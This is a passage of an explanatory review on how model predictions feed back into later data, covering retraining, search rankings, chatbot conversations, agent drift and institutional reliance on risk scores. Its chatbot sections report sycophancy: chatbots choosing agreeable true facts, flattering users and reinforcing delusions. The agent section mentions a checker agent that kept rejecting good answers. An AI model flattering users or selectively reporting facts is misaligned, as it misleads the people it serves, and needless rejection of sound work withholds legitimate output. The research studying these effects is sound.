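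A model can also damage the training data for a different model. In a second simulation, the New York hospitals used a model that warned of acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those patients survived instead. The death model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a hospital that checked only AUC would have missed most of the deterioration.

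The researchers tried two corrections. One gave the model a record of which patients' doctors had acted on a prediction, but the model came to rely on this information too heavily. The other removed those patients from the training data, which left fewer examples of the outcome to learn from. Both helped only partly, and both require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction. The researchers recommend that hospitals start doing so immediately.

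No hospital used these models on patients, and the researchers chose how often warnings would work. The simulation therefore shows that small effects could spoil retraining, but not how often this happens. Some loss of accuracy is also to be expected when warnings save lives, as with the preventive heart drug.

### Finding what the model does not influence

A more hopeful result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July. Even when a model strongly influences outcomes, they may also depend on something it does not influence, such as the quality of a video. Hardt calls this part the *stable signal* and proves that suitable retraining can recover it, up to a change of scale. In the simplest version,

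average outcome = *s* + β × prediction

where *s* is the contribution of the stable signal and β is now the strength of the model's influence.

Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will spend on each video and gives more prominence to those with higher predictions. Watch time is one tenth of a video's quality, measured in minutes, plus nine tenths of the prediction. Video A has a quality of 10 and video B a quality of 5, but the first model reverses these, predicting 5 minutes for A and 10 for B. After one retraining, the predictions are 5.5 and 9.5. After seven, A has overtaken B, at 7.6 to 7.4. Eventually the predictions reach 10 and 5. The first model's mistake fades, even though the predictions affect watch time far more than quality does at every step.

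If β is 1 or more, ordinary retraining doesn't settle, and in this example the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt's solution is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large predictions. Engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, but here it restrains the feedback. With a penalty of strength δ, each round of retraining gives

new prediction = (*s* + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

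If β is positive, this converges whenever β is less than 1 + δ, and the final prediction is *s*/(1 + δ − β). Suppose β is 2 and δ is 4. The final prediction is about 0.33 minutes for video A, for which *s* is 1, and about 0.17 minutes for video B, for which *s* is 0.5. A's prediction is still twice B's, which is the correct ratio, but people would watch A for about 1.67 minutes, five times as long as predicted.

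Hardt accepts this limit and says that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. The ranking may be enough for a platform that only has to decide which video to show first, but a hospital that gives care to patients above a 20% threshold needs the numbers to be right.

The result also applies to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. Some researchers worry that this could cause "model collapse", in which successive models lose important parts of the original data. Suppose 10% of the training data in each round is genuine and the rest comes from the latest model. The gap between the model and the genuine data then shrinks by 10% each round, and about a third of it remains after ten rounds. If developers also keep all the earlier data, the gap shrinks far more slowly. With the same 10% share in each new batch, each halving of the gap eventually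 requires the total number of rounds to grow about a thousandfold. These calculations assume that each model fits its training data perfectly.

### Equal groups with unequal predictions

Recovering the right ranking depends on the model influencing every case equally strongly. Hardt shows that if the influence β(*x*) varies between kinds of case, the stable prediction without a penalty is *s*(*x*)/(1 − β(*x*)). Two groups with the same stable signal *s*(*x*) can therefore get different predictions.

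In a hypothetical example, two groups of borrowers each have an underlying default rate of 10%. The model's predictions have no effect on the first group. In the second, each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate, perhaps because the lender charges more.

| Model | Prediction for the first group | Prediction for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
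| After one retraining | 10% | 15% |
| After two retrainings | 10% | 17.5% |
| Stable | 10% | 20% |

The stable predictions are correct, since 20% of the second group do default. The lender's use of the model causes the whole difference between the two groups, but someone comparing them could easily conclude that the second was twice as risky to begin with.

Regularisation does not remove the difference. With δ = 1, the predictions are 5% and 6.7%. A heavier penalty brings them closer together but also pushes both towards zero. With δ = 9, they are 1% and about 1.05%, far below the actual default rates.

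If nothing else is changing, the model's influence can be calculated by comparing successive models. The prediction for the second group rose by 5 points after the first retraining and by 2.5 after the next, so β is 2.5/5, or 0.5. Subtracting the model's influence from the first year's 15% default rate leaves 15 − 0.5 × 10, or 10%, the same as for the other group. Hardt shows that this calculation fails if the underlying rates or the model's influence also change over time. Once the predictions have settled, there are also no further changes to compare.

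### How much a search engine influences clicks

Search engine rankings affect which results people click, and this influence can be measured directly. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a randomised experiment without access to the companies' software. They built a browser extension that could alter the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements or shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, almost all on Google.

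Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. Swapping it with the third cut its clicks by more than half. The searches and results were otherwise the same, so the change in position caused the drop.

Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so all the rankings tested were close to performatively stable. An algorithm that simply ranked results by their clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with, and the clicks would seem to confirm that order. Engineers have long known about this bias, and many papers address how to correct click data for it.

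Clicks also depended on the result itself. When the extension moved the second or third result to the top position, it received fewer clicks than Google's usual first result did there. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues take this as a sign that Google's order reflects relevance better than the alternative orders did. In Hardt's terms, the clicks contain a stable signal as well as a strong effect of the ranking.

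The experiment measured immediate clicks, not whether people found what they needed or how Google's algorithm would change after learning from the new clicks. The researchers had also approached the participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to all users. However, in its antitrust case over Google's treatment of rival shopping services, the European Commission reported a similar loss of clicks in the UK when a result moved down two places.

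## True answers and valid steps in long conversations and agent tasks

Retraining can take months, but a chatbot's replies can affect its later ones within minutes. The language model processes the conversation so far before each reply, including its own earlier replies and the user's responses to them. If a reply makes the user more confident about an idea, the user's next message will often show that confidence, and the next reply will respond to it, which can create a feedback loop without any retraining.

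Software agents, which carry out a task over many steps, work similarly because the record of each step becomes input for the next.

### A chatbot that reports only facts

Some people have come away from long chatbot conversations convinced of bizarre ideas. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. Many people blame *sycophancy*, chatbots' tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Sycophancy arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them.

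An obvious remedy is to stop chatbots from making false statements. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to see whether that would be enough. The user in the model is an ideal reasoner who starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question and updates by the laws of probability. In the paper's example, the question is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose that they are safe. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

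1. The user states a view, choosing at random in proportion to belief. A user who thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous says so in 60% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger, like a news report of a severe allergic reaction. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
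3. The chatbot reports one of the two facts. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while an agreeable one picks a fact that supports the user's stated view if it has one.
4. The user updates, assuming that the chatbot picked at random. A fact that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. An undecided user moves from 50% to 60%.

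The agreeable chatbot never says anything false, but the user is wrong about how it chooses. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it reports an alarming fact unless both facts are reassuring, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The chance of an alarming fact is therefore as follows:

| View the user states | Impartial chatbot | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are dangerous | 40% | 64% |
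| Vaccines are safe | 40% | 16% |

If vaccines were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would report alarming facts 60% of the time. An agreeable chatbot reports them slightly more often than that to a user who keeps stating the false view that vaccines are dangerous, so the evidence looks to the user as it would if the view were true.

For an undecided user, the two rows of the table balance out, and 40% of facts are alarming with either chatbot. But a user who happens to see three more alarming facts than reassuring ones becomes 77% sure of danger. That user will usually state the false view, which raises the chance that the next fact is alarming to 53%. The belief then tends to strengthen itself. A user who has seen 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones is more than 99% sure of danger.

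### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. At the lowest level, the chatbot never chooses its reply to please the user, and at the highest it always does. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view.

The first chatbot could also make facts up. At the highest level of sycophancy, half of the users came to firmly believe the false view, because no real information reached them and they ended up with whichever view they had stated first. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became convinced of the false view than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up claims at random misled fewer people than one that made them up to agree with the user.

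Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowered the share of users convinced of the false view, but sycophancy in a tenth of replies was again enough to raise it significantly. The paper's settings imply that a chatbot that always picks agreeable facts convinces about 15% of users, compared with less than 1% for an impartial chatbot.

The next test used a warned user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but has to work out from the conversation how often it does so. The warning helped a great deal in every case. With the chatbot that made facts up, the rate was still above the impartial level when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell at higher levels of sycophancy because users could tell what was happening. With the factual chatbot, the rate kept rising as sycophancy increased. The factual chatbot misled warned users more, probably because a biased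 choice of true facts is harder to detect than invented facts.

A user who knew that the chatbot always picked agreeable facts could correct for it. After saying that vaccines are dangerous, this user would multiply the odds of danger by only 1.31 on hearing an alarming fact, because the chatbot would probably have found one anyway. The user would multiply the odds of safety by 2.25 on hearing a reassuring fact, because the chatbot would give one only if both facts were reassuring. People who use police records need to make a similar correction for where officers looked.

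The simulation can't show how often real people go wrong in this way. Its user has no other source of information and never loses interest. The researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily, but report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. They also argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it wouldn't be surprising if ordinary people were too. But a real person may give a chatbot's replies little weight or ask a doctor instead, which would make them harder to mislead than the simulated user.

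### Experiments with people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how the choice of true examples affects people. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

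The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences. For someone who guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one might show 2, 8, 14, both of which fit the true rule.

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
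| Even numbers that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot's own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw only confirming examples rarely found the rule, but they became more confident. The ordinary chatbot had a similar effect. Deliberately contradicting people helped less than showing them random examples, and its advantage over confirming examples was too small to rule out chance. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final rating, which may have affected the comparison. The task was also an abstract puzzle that took about five minutes.

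In a related result, Batista and Griffiths prove that ideal reasoners learn nothing on average from a chatbot that generates its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world. With the probabilities in the vaccine example, an undecided user would be equally likely to see an alarming fact and move to 60% or a reassuring one and move to 40%, so the average stays at 50%. But individual users still become more certain of one view or the other as the conversation continues.

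A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with others and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

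Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using the chatbot than those who had decided without it. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result, 82% expected the groups to move apart. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate, which convergence alone doesn't guarantee. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic reduced the convergence, but the groups still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot.

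Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. About 38% of the chatbot's arguments still went against the user's leaning, and people converged more when that share was higher. Participants in the number puzzle had little other information, because the confirming sequences contained nothing that could have changed their minds. The two results are compatible because selected truths are most dangerous when they are the only information a person gets.

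The experiment covered separate decisions, each with its own chat, so it could not show what happens over weeks of conversation about one belief. Batista and Griffiths report that a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard chatbots in that study had no such effect. Another 2025 study, by Cheng and colleagues, found that people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to one designed to be the opposite. That comparison doesn't show how people would have behaved with no chatbot.

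### Logs of delusional conversations

Researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions, but they can study conversations that have already gone wrong. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people, whom they found through the Human Line Project and media contacts. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

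The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of later ones. A user's message immediately affected the chatbot more than four times as strongly as the chatbot's affected the user, but the effect faded faster. The chatbot's own delusional messages influenced what it wrote next for longer, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns. These effects built up, and over whole conversations the chatbot's earlier output was the strongest influence measured. A chatbot could therefore keep a delusion going after the user's original message had lost its effect.

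These estimates show which messages tended to follow which, but something else could have caused both the earlier and the later messages. The 19 people were also far from typical users, so their logs can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

These chatbots didn't stick to the facts either, since they often endorsed impossible ideas. But some of their encouragement would probably have passed a test for false statements. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One, for example, told a user that an idea had "huge potential".

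Newer chatbots may behave better. At least ten of the 19 people mainly used GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a benchmark of simulated 20-turn conversations in which GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic and disagreed with users more often.

### How valid steps can miss the task

An agent can also go wrong by using too narrow a selection of facts. Suppose a company asks an agent to order 100 laptops, choosing the approved model that will cost the least over four years, including repairs. The figures are invented.

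| Laptop | Price | Repairs over four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $300 | $1,200 |
| B | $1,000 | $250 | $1,250 |
| C | $1,050 | $50 | $1,100 |

The agent doesn't have this table and has to look up each figure:

1. It retrieves the price list, which is correct and up to date.
2. It writes in its notes that A and B have the lowest prices, which is true.
3. It looks up the repair costs of A and B and gets the right figures.
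4. It calculates that A costs $50 less than B over four years, which is also right.
5. It orders 100 of laptop A, which is on the approved list and within the budget.

The retrieved figures match their sources, the conclusions follow from the figures, and the order breaks no rule. But laptop C would have saved the company $10,000. C disappeared from the agent's notes after the second step, and every later step was a sensible way to choose between A and B.

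This is consistent with the rule that valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. That rule is why mathematicians can trust a long proof once they have checked every line. The agent correctly concluded that laptop A costs less than laptop B, but the company had asked a different question.

Dropping C was a mistake given the agent's task, but a check of only whether the note about prices is true will pass that step. To catch the mistake, a checker would have to compare the step with the original request and notice that nobody had looked up C's repair costs. The O'Reilly commentary argues that adding more checks on single steps only moves the problem to a later stage.

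Real agents narrow their focus in similar ways. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that had to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. Its first search identified her, but it then ran three more searches about the same film. An extra check can also cause drift. In a multi-agent example from the paper, the agent that checked answers kept rejecting good ones because it accepted only answers that were beyond doubt.

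Agents can also lose part of the task when they summarise their own work. A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so many agents replace older records with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites research showing that these summaries can drop safety rules from the original instructions. A rule that hasn't mattered yet looks irrelevant to the work in progress. If the summary leaves it out, the agent can break the rule later, even though the summary describes the work accurately.

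### When agents leave the usual path

The best measurements of how agents go off course come from *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026), which analysed 7,003 attempts by 22 models at 108 tasks that required tools such as file readers, calendars and databases. Each model tried each task about three times. In 515 cases, a model both succeeded and failed at the same task, so a simple lack of ability can't explain those failures.

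For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful attempts. An attempt's score was the number of tools it shared with this set, divided by the number of different tools in the two combined. If the usual path has four tools and an agent uses three of them plus one other, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

Successful attempts scored 0.06 higher on average than failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5-point higher chance of success. The gap became detectable only about three quarters of the way through the attempts, which suggests that most failures did not come from a single mistake at the start.

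Lee also looked at 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls. The baseline chance of a call outside the usual set was 18.1%. When the previous call was outside that set, the chance rose by 22.7 percentage points, to about 41%. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, because each unusual call changes the information the agent has when it chooses the next one.

Part of this pattern has more innocent explanations. An agent that opens a web browser will probably use it for several calls in a row, whether or not that is a good idea. A tool outside the usual set may also be a suitable choice, since some tasks have more than one good solution. One unusual call raised the chance of another by almost as much in successful attempts (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so agents must often have recovered or found a different route that worked.

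The late gap could also be a result of failure, because an agent that gets stuck may never reach the tools that successful attempts use at the end, which would lower its score. Lee tried to rule out other explanations, for example by adjusting for the length of each attempt, and the gap remained. But Lee accepts that an unmeasured problem could both push an agent off the usual path and make it fail. The study is good evidence that departures come in runs, but weaker evidence that they cause failure.

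### Correct steps or accumulated errors?

Long tasks can also fail because agents make ordinary mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Chen and colleagues call this calculation a useful starting point, but find that real agents often don't match it. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a pattern of failure and rarely recovered. A full context window didn't seem to be the reason. The survey found no general theory that explains such results.

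Agents are getting much better at avoiding or correcting errors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. That length was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

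The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in the estimates of human working time could change it by a factor of 2.3, to about 12 or 62 hours. The doubling rate hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

If a model's chance of failing were the same in every hour of work, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete a four-hour task 90% of the time. A model that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete the four-hour task only 6% of the time. Accumulating errors therefore don't necessarily make long tasks impossible.

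But the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR could check. Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train models on thousands of tasks if a program can mark the final answer, and this training penalises an agent that reaches a wrong answer through valid steps. They have no such program for many of people's aims, so progress on checkable tasks may do less to prevent drift from those aims.

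Failures described as drift in reports from working systems often turn out to involve a mistake. In one case from *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), a system confused a client with someone who had a very similar record, retrieved the wrong person's profile, and correctly applied the company's risk rules to it. Every step passed its own check, and the problem took several days to find. The later steps were right given their inputs, but a better identity check would have caught the initial error. Pandey doesn't say how often such failures happen.

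*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives much more precise figures, including a fall in task success from 87% to 51% as agents drift. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows and depend on how Rath set up the simulation, so they can't show how much real agents drift.

The size of each problem is therefore unknown. Batista and Griffiths measured a harmful effect from true examples alone, but in a short puzzle. Lee studied real agents, but didn't determine which of their steps were wrong. To separate drift from accumulated error, researchers would have to review failed attempts and judge each step by the information the agent had at the time. They could then count the failures that contained no wrong step.

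## How an institution's use of a model entrenches its effects

People can stop using a chatbot whenever they like. An organisation may find it much harder to give up a model once its staff, budget and paperwork depend on it. *Institutional uptake* is the process by which an organisation builds a model's outputs into its rules, budgets, records and skills. It can strengthen all four premises of the general argument, as it might at the bank that charged risky borrowers more:

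| Step | What might happen at the bank | Premise it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| A score becomes a threshold or default | Staff charge 14% whenever the estimated risk is 8% or more | Outputs change what people do |
| Budgets and staff follow the score | The bank hires debt collectors for the high-risk group | What people do changes later outcomes |
| Outputs enter the files | A "high-risk" label stays on a borrower's record, and staff later treat it as a fact | People judge outputs against the records they have |
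| People lose the skill or information to disagree | Loan officers who used to interview applicants leave | The records do not measure the aim |

The last row is relevant to the aim because an experienced loan officer may know things that aren't in the files, such as which borrowers could manage 8% interest but not 14%. Staff can also ignore a model, and the evidence for this is at least as good as the evidence for entrenchment.

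### A score becomes a default

Adding a recommended action to a score can change what staff do even if the scores stay the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures this using a change in Kentucky's bail system.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. During the study, officers used a checklist to score the risk of rearrest or a missed court date, with 0 to 5 points counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a couple of words, such as "flight risk".

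Albright compared cases on either side of the 14-point line before and after the law. The recommendation made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common for cases near the line. This estimate accounts for the law's other change, which required judges to consider the risk level. They had already done so in about 80% of cases.

Where the state drew the line was a policy choice. Its line gave 90% of defendants a recommendation for release without money bail, although judges had previously granted such release to only 32%. A line at 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing.

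Albright suggests that the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. In a simplified version of the paper's model, suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer 10 units of blame. Release then carries an expected penalty of 1 unit for the judge. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge considers as bad as 1 unit of blame, so its expected penalty is 0.5 and the judge chooses it. If the judge can point to the state's recommendation, the blame for misconduct might fall to 4 units. The expected penalty for release is then only 0.4, so the judge lets the defendant go, although the predicted risk is still 10%. The data fit this account but don't prove it, since judges may instead have deferred to the legislature.

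Kentucky wanted more releases and got them, but fear of blame could also make staff follow a harmful default. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after an algorithm had rated that person high-risk.

### Budgets and staff follow the number

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described how American law schools reorganised themselves around the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. The rankings rewarded high admission-test scores, so schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants who scored well. Schools also spent money on brochures to impress the academics and lawyers who rated their reputations. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates to improve their employment figures.

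Part of this was gaming, as Goodhart's law would predict. But the rankings also created real differences between schools. If a school slips a few places for no good reason, strong applicants may go elsewhere. The next year's class is then weaker, which makes a lower ranking correct by the magazine's measures. A school that wanted to return to need-based scholarships would risk falling further, even if its staff thought the rankings were a poor guide to legal education.

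School rankings are public, so applicants and employers respond to them, not just the schools. A hospital's internal risk score is not public, so its effect on budgets may be weaker.

In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a model that changed what it was supposed to measure. In 1973 economists published a formula for what an option should cost. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. At first, market prices in Chicago often differed from the formula. Traders then began carrying sheets of calculated prices, buying options that looked cheap and selling those that looked expensive, which pushed market prices towards the formula. By the mid-1980s the two matched closely. MacKenzie acknowledges that cheaper trading also made the formula's assumptions more realistic.

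Option prices stopped matching the formula after the stock market crash of October 1987, and the gap persisted. MacKenzie argues that a popular method of protecting investments, based on the same theory, may have made the crash worse. Widespread use of a model can therefore make it more accurate for years and then help create the conditions in which it fails.

### Decisions that later count as evidence

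Child-protection agencies receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In Douglas County, Colorado, staff can consult a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that the child will enter out-of-home care within two years (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*).

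Whether a child enters care depends partly on what officials decide. If a high score leads them to investigate a family and remove a child, the files will show a correct prediction whether or not the child was in danger. The investigation also becomes part of the family's history, which the tool uses to calculate later scores. Developers trained the original version on records from the rest of the Denver area, so Douglas County's own decisions couldn't affect how that version weighed family history, but they could if the county retrained the tool on its own files.

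*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors a risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, which suggests that the decisions helped.

An institution can come to treat its past decisions as evidence even without a predictive model. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for none. When engineers found damage after a flight, they analysed it, concluded that a safety margin remained and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next review started from that conclusion, and each safe return seemed to support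 it.

In January 1986 the seals failed after an unusually cold night, and all seven people aboard *Challenger* died. The record of safe flights was accurate, but it came from warmer launches. Some engineers had argued against launching the evening before, but their data did not convince managers. Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance" and stressed that people had mostly followed the rules.

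### Losing the skill to disagree

A colonoscopy lets a doctor find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors who regularly use such a tool become worse at finding adenomas without it.

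Four Polish centres introduced a tool at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. Researchers compared the three months before the tool was introduced with the three months after. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
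| Afterwards, with the tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

If the fall was a real loss of skill, it could easily mislead a hospital. A manager who looked only at the later period would correctly find that the tool raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but would miss that doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI for the same reason, if the doctors in them also use AI on other patients. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it could be chance.

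The study can't show that AI caused the fall in unaided detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have had less time to look, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

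Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so there was no sign that doctors were missing more of the most worrying growths.

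van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a less alarming explanation. They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

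A larger Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' share was no higher after the AI period than before it.

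Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss might disappear once doctors work without the tool. AI also made no difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while they were using it, which suggests they may not have relied on it. Their results also don't rule out a fall of roughly 5 points, close to the Polish estimate.

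Evidence from Japan is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors may have improved with practice during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling remains a plausible risk, but researchers have yet to establish it.

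### Caseworkers who set the score aside

In Douglas County, staff rarely gave the score enough weight for its effects to become entrenched. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports to investigate. The county had randomly given some teams access to the score. These teams read the report and the family's history and discussed the case before looking at the score.

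Caseworkers accepted scores without question when they matched their own judgment. They tended to ignore scores in the middle of the scale, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of entering care for each score, from less than 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score.

When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually looked for reasons it was wrong. In one case they decided not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the agency had already looked into the family's past problems. They also knew that the tool did not read the current report. One caseworker guessed that a child who had just been injured might have scored 1 if the family had no history with the authorities.

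The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions. Only two decisions changed because of a score, and in both, a high score led the team to act on a report it had planned to close. But one team worried that a supervisor might overrule it because of the score, which resembles the concern about blame in Kentucky.

These observations come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Staff might rely on the score more after years of use, or if they had less time. In Northampton County, scores did change decisions, though mainly for the children at highest risk.

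Adopting risk tools appears to have a small effect across many agencies. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined 121 counties in eight states and found that adoption reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. The decrease was concentrated among children at relatively low risk and among Black and Hispanic children.

### Judges who depart from the recommendation

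Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s so that judges could send fewer low-risk people to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety.

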